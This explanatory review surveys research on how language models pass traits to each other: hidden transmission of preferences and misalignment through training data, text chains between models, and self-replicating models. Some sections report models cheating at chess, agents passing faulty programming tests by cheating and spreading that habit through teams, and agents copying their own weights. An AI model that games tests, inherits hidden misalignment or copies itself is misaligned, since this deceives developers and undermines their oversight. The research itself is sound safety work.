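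Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the traits in the data. They read many examples and asked language models to classify others, but neither method reliably found signs of a trait. Showing the examples to a model in its prompt didn't reliably reveal the trait either. Text can therefore change a model through training while having little visible effect in a prompt.

### Misalignment, skills and a hidden rule

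A preference for owls is harmless, so Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher, which had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output, but students trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only what was correct and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on this reasoning gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

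Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, measured a narrower kind of bad behavior, cheating at chess. The model could win the game only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The teacher tried to cheat in every game. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for control students.

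The same researchers tested a skill that no model could already have. They built a tiny neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a Qwen model on 50,000 examples of its inputs and outputs. This teacher then wrote word lists and answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed all digits from them. They scored predictions of the random network's outputs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The teacher scored 0.92, the student 0.38, and the best linear formula 0.27.

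The student scored 0.38 only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position. A student trained on the words the teacher wrote scored 0.00. It still learned to reply with four whole numbers every time, which the original model did 0.1 percent of the time. The effect was weaker for two other random networks.

Ordinary text was enough to pass on a skill that the student already had in a weak form. The student, a Qwen model, correctly counted how often a letter occurs in a string of words 27.3 percent of the time. Training on answers to unrelated instructions from a teacher that counted well raised this to 44.1 percent, while a control student scored 26.6 percent. When the researchers changed only the weights that relate each token to the others, in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8 percent, a gain nearly half as large as the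 teacher's.

Students can also pick up a conditional rule. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise, then had it write number lists. The student answered in French 23.5 percent of the time after female names from the teacher's training and 20.2 percent after new ones, but never after male names.

### A theorem about one small step

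Cloud and colleagues proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher, regardless of its content, moves the student toward the teacher. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, write the core of the argument in a few symbols. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let Δ be the change that gave the teacher its trait, so that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ. Let z(θ) be the outputs that the student learns to match, and let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If Δ is small, then

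z(θ₀ + Δ) − z(θ₀) ≈ JΔ

The student is still at θ₀, so JΔ is exactly the gap it has to close. A gradient step of size η to close that gap changes the student's weights by

δ = η·JᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows whether the two point in similar directions:

δ·Δ = η·‖JΔ‖²

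The right-hand side is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The student never steps away from the teacher, and it steps toward the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs at all.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2), and the teacher's change is (0.3, 0.1). The teacher's output rises by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With η = 1, the student's step is 0.5·(1, 2) = (0.5, 1.0). The student changes the second weight more than the first, although the teacher did the opposite. But the two changes are 45 degrees apart, so the student still moves partly in the teacher's direction.

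The argument fails if the student and teacher start with different weights. The gap between their outputs then includes all their original differences, and the student's table J differs from the teacher's, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers one step, but real training takes hundreds or thousands, each starting from slightly different weights. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens after the first step, using an experiment that Cloud and colleagues had introduced. It uses a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. They trained a teacher on digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's extra outputs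 on images of random noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the extra outputs can carry information about digits because both kinds of output depend on the same earlier layers.

The student never saw a digit or a label, yet it recognized 55 percent of digits on average over 100 runs, where guessing would give about 10 percent. Its training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would have improved digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But the cosine was positive on 78 percent of steps, and the small gains added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the helpful part of each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the small gains caused the improvement in a small network, but it doesn't show that every training step in a large language model works the same way.

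The theorem also doesn't predict how much of a trait a student will pick up. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students to match the teachers' answers on digits alone. Students with a small, simple network confused the two 41 percent as often as their teachers. Students with convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, hardly ever did, and students with a simulated quantum network did so 95 percent as often. All the students shared their teachers' starting point, but the networks differed in how much of the change behind the confusion also affected the digit outputs.

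When Zhang and Chen trained student models to match their teachers' extra outputs on noise, the students' accuracy first rose and then fell as the teachers moved further from the shared starting point. The approximation behind the theorem holds only near that point.

Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a teacher whose preference for owls comes from a system prompt. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so Δ is zero and the teacher's weights are identical to the student's starting weights.

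### Students that don't share the teacher's weights

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model, but not those based on Qwen2.5. The exception was transfer between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The researchers thought both models had probably come from the same earlier checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026, widened the condition to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

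Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated different meanings of "the same model" by using families of small language models whose starting weights and order of training data they could vary independently. Most were Pythia models with 160 million weights. Each student trained on number lists from a teacher that favored a particular animal. The table shows the share of students that favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and the typical gain in that animal's probability among those students.

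| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Students rarely beat every control by luck, so even the weakest rows are far above chance. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but the effect is usually much smaller without them. The medians understate this difference because they leave out the students that didn't beat the controls. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often took so much training that the students became worse at ordinary text.

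Among OLMo models, sharing only the training text gave a larger median gain (3.4 points) than sharing only the starting weights (2.1 points). The similarity of the finished models may be what matters, and starting from the same weights is one way to achieve it.

Tang and colleagues also let students write their own text and learn from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students built on the same model as their teacher had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include one for the word "bear", even where the text mentions no animal. When the researchers excluded animal names from a version of this training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million. Much of this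 transfer between different models seems to rely on the meaning of words, unlike transfer through numbers.

Tang and colleagues paired snapshots from different stages of a model's pretraining as teacher and student. In some cases, an early snapshot was better at passing a preference on to later ones than at acquiring one. Within the Pythia models, the product of a teacher score and a student score, corrected for how close together the snapshots were, explained at least 95 percent of the variation in transfer.

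The same steep drop occurs between larger models from different companies. Feng and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B to love cats, had it write a million number lists, and trained both a Qwen student and a Llama-3.1-8B student on the lists. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the adapter. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. They ran each setting only once, but a smaller experiment with two runs showed the same gap.

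Preferences pass between model families much more easily through ordinary language than through number sequences. In a post titled *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov and colleagues reported that models from three families picked up a liking for places, people or a religion from text written by one Gemma model, even when the text had been heavily filtered. They studied the effect further in *Phantom Transfer* (2026). According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that such text keeps faint traces of meaning that people and language models can often spot. For Catholicism, these traces include words such as "grace" and "reverence". Any model that has learned English can respond to those associations, so this transfer is closer to ordinary learning from hints than to the owl experiment.

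### A direction inside the model

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose how a prompt about cats can influence another model through numbers. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behavior, for example to make it more likely to talk about cats.

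Blank and colleagues calculated two such vectors. The teacher's vector is the average difference in activations between the model with the cat prompt and the same model with a neutral prompt. The student's is the average difference between the student and the original model, both with a neutral prompt. During training, the student's vector turned steadily toward the teacher's. The cosine between the control students' vectors and the teacher's stayed at about 0.1.

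The researchers then added the student's vector to the original model, which made it favor the animal without any training. Undoing the change along that vector in the trained student removed more than half of the preference. When they kept the cat prompt but removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its lists, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, students acquired the preference again.

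On this account, a vector that represents cats in one model also has side effects on unrelated text, such as making some numbers slightly more likely. A student can predict the teacher's lists better by learning the same vector, which then also affects its answers about animals. This helps with the gap in the theorem, since adding a fixed vector to the activations amounts to a small change in the weights. In another model, the vector for cats has different side effects, so training on the lists pushes that model toward a different vector. OLMo's own trait vectors made it harder for OLMo to predict number lists from a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

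The evidence for a single vector is good for simple preferences but has limits. Blank and colleagues found that the animals whose vectors steered Qwen2.5-7B well were mostly those that students learned to favor. The vectors for rabbits and frogs did not steer it well, and students did not learn to favor those animals. But Feng and colleagues got strong transfer for both animals with the same model, using the smallest adapter and a carefully chosen learning rate. Some traits that appear not to transfer may therefore only need different training, although Feng and colleagues counted mentions of the animal in everyday answers rather than stated favorites.

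Tang and colleagues found no detectable link between how well a trait's vector steered their models and transfer after controlling for the strength of the teacher's preference. The account fits skills less well than preferences. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the single vector that best predicted their random network. The vector did about as well as the student on familiar kinds of input (0.39 against 0.38) but much worse on inputs outside the training range (0.11 against 0.29).

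It is also unclear which features of the lists convey the preference. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's replies, then made new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. The new lists had no meaningful order, but they kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Earlier experiments on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma had found that shuffling numbers between replies removed most of the effect. The frequencies alone can therefore produce most of the transfer in some models, but not in those where the sequence matters.

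### Related traits and lost attitudes

Students often acquire traits related to the teacher's as well. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the output of teachers with various favorite colors, animals and cities, and measured how much the probability of each of the 30 answers in a category rose. Training on the output of a teacher that favored emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3 percent of 900 tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favorite.

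Of the 30 traits tested, the teacher's trait gained the most in 24.7 percent of tests, compared with the 3.3 percent expected from picking one at random. The gains also clustered among related traits, such as similar colors or animals of the same group. Early in training, students shifted toward a whole group of similar traits, and the differences between those traits grew later.

These clusters count against one explanation of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as essentially a random network when it writes numbers. This explains why the student needs nearly the same weights as the teacher to pick up a trait from the numbers. But it also implies that prompts about lions and tigers needn't leave similar patterns in the data, or that similar data needn't produce similar traits in the student. Zhao and Zhong found that related traits did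 tend to increase together, across several model families and kinds of data.

A student can pick up a teacher's topic without picking up the teacher's attitude toward it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) compared number lists from teachers prompted to love cats with lists from teachers prompted to hate them. When asked which animal they love, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42 percent of answers, students of the cat-hating teacher in 39 percent, and the original model in 8 percent. When asked which animal they hate, two of the three students of the cat-hating teacher almost never named a cat, while the third did so 60 percent of the time.

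The result was different for the color crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favorite in 65 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for students of a teacher that hated it. So the attitude sometimes transfers, but a student can also inherit a strong interest in a subject and come to like what its teacher disliked.

### Copying or rebuilding?

The test of changing an arbitrary detail clearly shows inheritance here. Changing the teacher's favorite animal changes which animal the student favors, and control students show no such shift. The random network is an even better detail to test, because a model would not produce that network's outputs unless it had somehow learned them from the network. A student that predicts those outputs better than a linear formula must have received information about them from its teacher.

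The student still reconstructs the information. Feng and colleagues gave their Qwen and Llama students exactly the same lists, so the large difference between the results came entirely from the students. An exactly copied weight file doesn't depend on its receiver in this way. In the equation from the start, c, which measures fidelity, would have to vary with the pair of models as well as with the trait.

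The dependence on similar weights also means that the student usually gets much of what it shares with the teacher by exact copying, before it trains on the teacher's output. In the owl experiment, the student starts as an exact copy of the model behind the teacher, so the number lists only have to convey the effect of one sentence in a prompt. Training then turns that effect into a change in the student's weights, and anyone who copies the weight file also copies that change.

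Developers also can't judge a dataset by testing it on one student or with one training method, because the outcome depends on both. The *Nature* paper recommends that safety evaluations examine where models and their training data came from, as well as how the models behave.

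## Text and habits passed along chains of models

In the owl experiment, training on text changed the student's weights. Text can also pass between models without training, when each model reads what the last one wrote, works on it and passes on the result. Anything in the final text was either carried through every step or added by a model along the way. Psychologists have used chains like this, which work like the game of telephone, to study human memory and communication since the 1930s.

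### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six language models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral. Each chain used one model and one instruction, which was to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. The first step used a text written by a person, and each later step used the previous output. They ran five chains from each of 20 starting texts, or 100 chains for every combination of model and instruction.

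Software measured four properties of the text at each step. Toxicity was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text was rude or disrespectful. Positivity was scored from −1 to 1. Difficulty was a readability index that estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, and length was the number of characters.

To find the attractors, the researchers plotted each chain's final value for a property against its starting value and fitted a straight line:

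final = I + s·initial

This is the earlier equation for imperfect inheritance, with s in place of c and 50 steps in place of one. If another 50 steps would have the same effect, the attractor's position is

l = I/(1 − s)

The researchers call 1 − s the attractor's strength, so a strength of 1 means that the starting text makes no difference.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but any slope slightly below 1 counts, so the strength of attraction is more informative. Attraction was strongest when the models continued the text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. Rephrasing has to keep the meaning of the input, while a continuation need not repeat any of it. A further experiment that varied only how much freedom the instruction gave had the same result. In tests on one model, raising the temperature,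 which makes the model pick less probable words more often, strengthened attraction for rephrasing and taking inspiration but not for continuing.

Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other properties and soon fell almost to zero. To find out why, Perez and colleagues compared two base models with the assistants fine-tuned from them. Fine-tuning strengthened the attraction for toxicity and weakened it for difficulty. It barely changed the position of the toxicity attractor, so the base models already tended toward harmless text, perhaps because developers had filtered the training data. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning strengthens attraction where people mostly agree on what they want, but two models are too few to establish this.

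A model's first output can be a poor predictor of later outputs in its chain. When the instruction was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

### What survives 100 retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Flash to run 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. At every step, they instructed the model to share the important parts of the information with the next AI agent. They tracked 26 details in one text, an invented 195-word news story about library renovations. On average, 8.8 details survived, and the story shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but half of the percentages, quotations and hedges were gone within one to three steps.

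The instruction to share the important parts is close to a request for a summary, so the shrinking is weak evidence of Gemini's own tendencies. A more revealing experiment used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but different degrees of certainty. On a certainty scale from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all ended near 4.4. The five most tentative versions started 3.06 points below the five most confident and ended 0.25 points below them. About 8 percent of the original difference therefore survived all 100 steps, and the pull toward the attractor removed the rest.

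Some traits survived much better than others. In chains that began with an emotional post about changing jobs, a judge model still classified 96 percent of the anxious posts as anxious at the end, but only 4 percent of the disgusted posts as disgusted.

Some of the changes in these chains resemble selection. An environmental argument for building more housing kept 34 percent of its content when it was passed along alone and 14 percent when the text also contained rival arguments. The presence of rivals generally reduced the content kept from arguments that people find strong by less than it did for weak ones, although the difference was not statistically significant across all the arguments.

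### Why a chain can end at the learners' expectations

The standard mathematical account of such chains is older than large language models. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed chains of learners who each infer a language from what the previous learner says, and then speak it to the next one. Each learner has a *prior*, which is the probability they give to each language before hearing anything. They update it by Bayes' rule:

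P(h | d) = P(d | h)·P(h)/P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as a language, and d is the data the learner hears. Suppose each learner picks a language at random according to these updated probabilities, which statisticians call sampling. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain gets longer, the chance that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner spoke.

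The main step of the proof shows that once the speakers' languages are distributed according to the prior, they stay that way. Such speakers produce each piece of data d with probability P(d). The next learner then picks language h with a probability equal to the sum of P(h | d)·P(d) over all possible data, which is P(h) again. The chain also approaches the prior from any starting point, by a general theorem about random processes, as long as every language can eventually lead to every other.

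Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages, A and B, that have only the word "gavagai" and use it for different sets of objects. The languages agree about half of all objects. Learners give A a prior probability of 0.6. Each learner hears how the previous one responds to a single object, and speakers make a mistake 5 percent of the time. There are three cases:

- If the languages agree about the object, the learner finds out nothing and picks A with probability 0.6.
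- If the response fits A, the learner picks A with probability 0.95·0.6/(0.95·0.6 + 0.05·0.4) = 0.966.
- If the response fits B, the learner picks A with probability 0.05·0.6/(0.05·0.6 + 0.95·0.4) = 0.073.

When the previous learner speaks B, these cases occur 50, 2.5 and 47.5 percent of the time, so the chance that the next learner speaks A is 0.5·0.6 + 0.025·0.966 + 0.475·0.073 = 0.359. When the previous learner speaks A, that chance is 0.761. Repeating the calculation for each learner in turn gives the probability that a later learner speaks A.

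| Steps after the first learner | First learner spoke A | First learner spoke B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| 3 | 62.6% | 56.1% |
| 5 | 60.4% | 59.4% |

These probabilities follow the inheritance equation exactly, with the attractor at 0.6 and c at 0.40. Clearer evidence raises c and slows the drift, but the chain still converges to the prior unless the evidence always identifies the language. In that case, every learner learns the same language as the first.

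The outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable language instead of sampling. They then adopt B only when the response fits B. A learner taught by a B speaker adopts A with probability 0.525, and one taught by an A speaker adopts B with probability 0.025, so in the long run 0.525/(0.525 + 0.025), or 95.5 percent, speak A. The result is the same for any prior for A between 50 and 95 percent, so a slight preference can become nearly universal, and nobody could tell from the outcome how strong it was.

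It is uncertain how well the theorem describes language models. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses chains to estimate what models expect, but notes that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) asks whether models sample or decide deterministically. Whether such estimates mean anything depends on the answer. The theorem also assumes that all learners have the same prior and that each learns from only one other. When learners learn from several others, the outcome no longer depends on the prior alone. Perez and colleagues avoid these questions by fitting a line to the texts, without assuming that models have priors.

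Chains of learners can also settle on something easy to learn but not very useful. In *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024), copies of Llama 3 70B learned invented words for groups of colored shapes, used them to communicate and passed them on. The vocabularies became easier to learn over generations, as they do in experiments with people, but some degenerated in ways that human languages don't.

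### Do different models share attractors?

If a chain converges on its learners' expectations, chains of different models should converge on different results. Perez and colleagues found such a difference in length, with texts becoming shorter on average for GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B and longer for GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The wording began to alternate between two forms instead of settling on one. In one chain, a Senate rule "serves as a safeguard" in one version, "acts as a protection" in the next, and is called a safeguard again in the one after that. Griffiths and Kalish had described the same pattern for learners who always switch languages. A model that has to reword a sentence is in a similar position, because the version from two steps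 earlier is again a valid answer. When the researchers asked for a wording different from the last two versions, the cycle grew to three forms.

The alternation continued when four models took turns in one chain. Llama3-8B also assigned increasing probabilities to the other models' paraphrases as the chains went on. Wang and colleagues infer that many models tend toward the same forms of text.

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, tested models without giving them a task. Starting from 96 random pairs of tokens, the models repeatedly added the most probable next token after the last two, and Vera Zúñiga measured the share of runs that ended up repeating one token forever. Placing the same nine-token text before the pairs moved this share toward zero in four models and toward 100 percent in two. Vera Zúñiga argues that this doesn't contradict the paraphrasing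 result, because the two experiments measure different things. The shared attractor may come from the instruction to paraphrase, which assistants from different companies have learned to follow in similar ways. Repeating the paraphrasing experiment with other instructions or with base models would test this.

Wang and colleagues show that different models alternate in the same way, but their evidence that the models tend toward the same wording is weaker. When models take turns, each one works on text the others have already shaped, so the chain could settle on a compromise that none of them would reach alone. The researchers also passed on the most probable of ten candidates at every step, and the cycle was weaker when they picked one at random. A better test is to start separate chains from the same text, each with a different model, and compare where they end. Perez and colleagues did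 this for their four properties. Toxicity ended near zero for every model, while length changed in different directions, so whether models share an attractor seems to depend on the property.

### Strategies handed down in a donor game

Agents can also pass on a way of acting through text. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents running on the same model play a game, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each round, a donor decided how much to give a partner, who received twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its units. Donors could see how generous the partner had been in the previous round. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' written strategies as advice and adapted them into their own. The experiment ran five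 times with each of three models, for ten generations each time.

The outcomes differed greatly by model. In each model's best run, the average share agents donated rose 4.35 percent per generation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.23 percent with Gemini 1.5 Flash, but fell 1.65 percent with GPT-4o. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation opened by donating 20 percent, and one from the tenth opened with 6 percent. The corresponding Claude strategies opened with 40 and 62 percent.

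Selection may explain part of this. Claude's strategies were better at withholding donations from selfish partners, so generous agents were more likely to survive. But new Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A consistent shift like this would change a population's generosity even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes point out that separating the two effects would require testing new agents' strategies against a fixed set of opponents.

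The starting point also mattered. In the two of five Claude runs that never developed much cooperation, the first generations donated 44 and 47 percent on average, compared with 50 to 54 percent in the other three. Five runs can't establish a threshold, but the pattern would fit a system in which populations tend to settle into one of two states, depending on the first generation's strategies.

The inherited texts also picked up useless instructions. A tenth-generation Claude strategy called for larger donations in the last 14 percent of rounds, although the agents never knew how many rounds remained.

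### How cheating spreads in teams

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied cheating on programming tests, a habit developers don't want models to pass on. The 17 experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round it played. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

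Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The effect varied between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking may differ in other settings, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

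Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. These two figures are weaker evidence of causation than the team experiments, because Vaid no longer controlled which agents had cheating neighbors after the first round. Agents can also start cheating for other reasons. In a separate experiment, 14 percent cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none cheated when the record was empty.

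### A copied cheat or a readiness to cheat

An agent that cheats after reading a teammate's code may have copied a specific trick from it. Alternatively, reading the code may have made the agent more likely to break the rule, and it then found its own way to cheat.

Agents can become ready to cheat without an example to copy. When Vaid told lone agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and weren't given that sentence. The same sentence explains why a third of the agents in the first teams cheated in round one, before anyone had submitted anything. In the experiment that showed lone agents a working cheat, all those that cheated wrote original code.

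But agents also learned a method from the example. An anonymous snippet of cheating code, with no sign that anyone had accepted it, raised cheating among lone agents from 4 to 12 of 60. Most agents used a cheat even when the record labeled it rejected. The details of the code also mattered. 48 of 84 agents followed a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 followed one written by the experimenters, a difference that a general readiness to cheat wouldn't explain.

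The experiments that changed only the label best separate the effect of approval from the effect of seeing the method, because the method stays the same. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 percent with one added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Approval therefore adds to the effect of seeing the method, but many agents cheat without approval. Vaid also looked for a signal of permission in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 1 matches being told that cheating is allowed. The accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the unlabeled one 0.35, but the margins of error overlap.

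Whatever the agents acquired did not last long outside the original text. In one experiment, they moved on to a second problem with an empty record, where the first problem's code was no use. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 percent of the rest. They may have become more willing to cheat, or learned a general technique for getting past faulty tests. They could also still see the first problem in the conversation, including any cheating they had done themselves. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

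Changing an arbitrary detail in the record, as in other tests of inheritance, would help show what models pick up from it. One record could show a teammate editing the test file, and another a teammate hard-coding the expected answer. If the models that read each record mostly used the cheat they had seen, they would have picked up a specific method. If both groups used the same mixture of cheats, they would have picked up only a readiness to cheat, and the method would have come from their own tendencies.

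## Language models made to reproduce by copying, by genome and by teaching

The agents in the telephone chains and the donor game passed text to models that already existed. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, studied what happens when a model's text or weights are used to create a new model, which can then reproduce in turn. One common definition of life is anything that reproduces and evolves by natural selection, and Hintze asked whether a language model could meet it.

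The study compares five modes of reproduction.

| Mode | What the child inherits | Source of variation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | All the weights, exactly | None | Reproduces but can't evolve |
| Genome | A text that the child memorizes | Errors in writing out the text | Copying improves under selection |
| Weights as genome | The weights, slightly altered | Random changes to the weights | Dies out, stalls or stops mutating |
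| Teaching | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the genome | Genome nearly exact, knowledge partial |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a body of training text | Changes to the training text | Not tested |

For the first mode, copying, Hintze relied on earlier work by Pan and colleagues, in which AI agents copied the files holding their own weights. The genome and weights-as-genome experiments used tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights, so that making a new one took little computing. The genome experiments ran in a sandbox that gave each model no access to the network or to its parent's weight file. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code and ran the experiments, and Hintze, the study's only author, checked its work.

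### A text that each new model memorizes

The mathematician John von Neumann showed that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself that it uses both as instructions for building its offspring and as something to copy into it. Hintze's genome is a text that serves both purposes. It specifies how to train a new model, and the new model learns to recite it.

In this mode, the child starts with random weights instead of inheriting its parent's. It memorizes the genome and writes it out again one character at a time. The software samples each character, so it occasionally picks a wrong one. These errors are the mutations, and the next child trains on the text that contains them. Claude Opus 4.5 recited its training document by the same kind of process, but here every generation recites its genome.

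In three successive generations of the first lineage, with 20 offspring texts each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. If every character is equally likely to be miscopied, the error rate is about one in 5,000 characters. No inexact copy produced a working child, because a change almost anywhere in a program breaks it.

To test whether mutations are inherited, Hintze added about 1,000 characters that had no effect on how the program ran. In one descendant, the word "ever" in this added text became "evs." All 20 of that model's offspring had the same error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them. Because the error is so arbitrary, its recurrence is very good evidence that it was inherited.

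Writing a working genome took a capable model. Five of nine leading models wrote one, as did two of seven open models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the eighteen models that Hintze ran locally, most of them smaller, succeeded.

### From 5.5 to 92 percent exact copies

The first genome already copied itself too accurately to show whether selection could improve its copying. Hintze therefore started a population of 100 models from one that copied itself poorly. Only 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. The starting model's genome stored settings such as network size in a form that errors could change without breaking the program. Each model received the same computing budget and used part of it for its own training and the rest to produce offspring. A random draw from all the offspring formed the next generation. Nobody scored the models, so a lineage could grow only by producing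 more offspring or more that worked.

After 16 generations, 92 percent of offspring were exact copies. By the same rough calculation as before, the error rate fell from about one in 950 characters to about one in 33,000. Two mutations account for the change. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings. One made the network wider, and the other made it learn faster. The original model made 2 exact copies in 24 attempts, a descendant with the first mutation made 12 in 21, and one with both made 21 in 25. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

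The population nearly died out in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked. Hintze reports only one such population, so the result shows that selection can improve copying but not how reliably it does so.

In an earlier version, the population died out in generation 18. Models that used less compute in training reproduced proportionally more, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, and none of its offspring could reproduce.

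### What selection kept and what drifted

Hintze then followed three single lineages for longer. At each step, the best of the tested offspring replaced the parent, even if the parent was better. The genomes carried different extra content: a short story that had no effect, a list of facts, and a table of 64 letters that controlled a simple agent in a game.

In the story lineage, selection favored copying that was accurate and used little compute. The compute needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold, but the story decayed. By step 300 it had lost its title, "answer" had become "answe", and the text had shrunk from 2,141 to 1,282 characters. The wording could drift freely, but selection probably favored the shorter length, since shorter text takes less compute to copy.

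This decay differs from the changes in the telephone chains, where large models rewrote texts toward forms they tended to produce. A tiny model trained only on its genome hasn't learned the English it would need to correct "answe", so it passes the error on as faithfully as it would the correct word.

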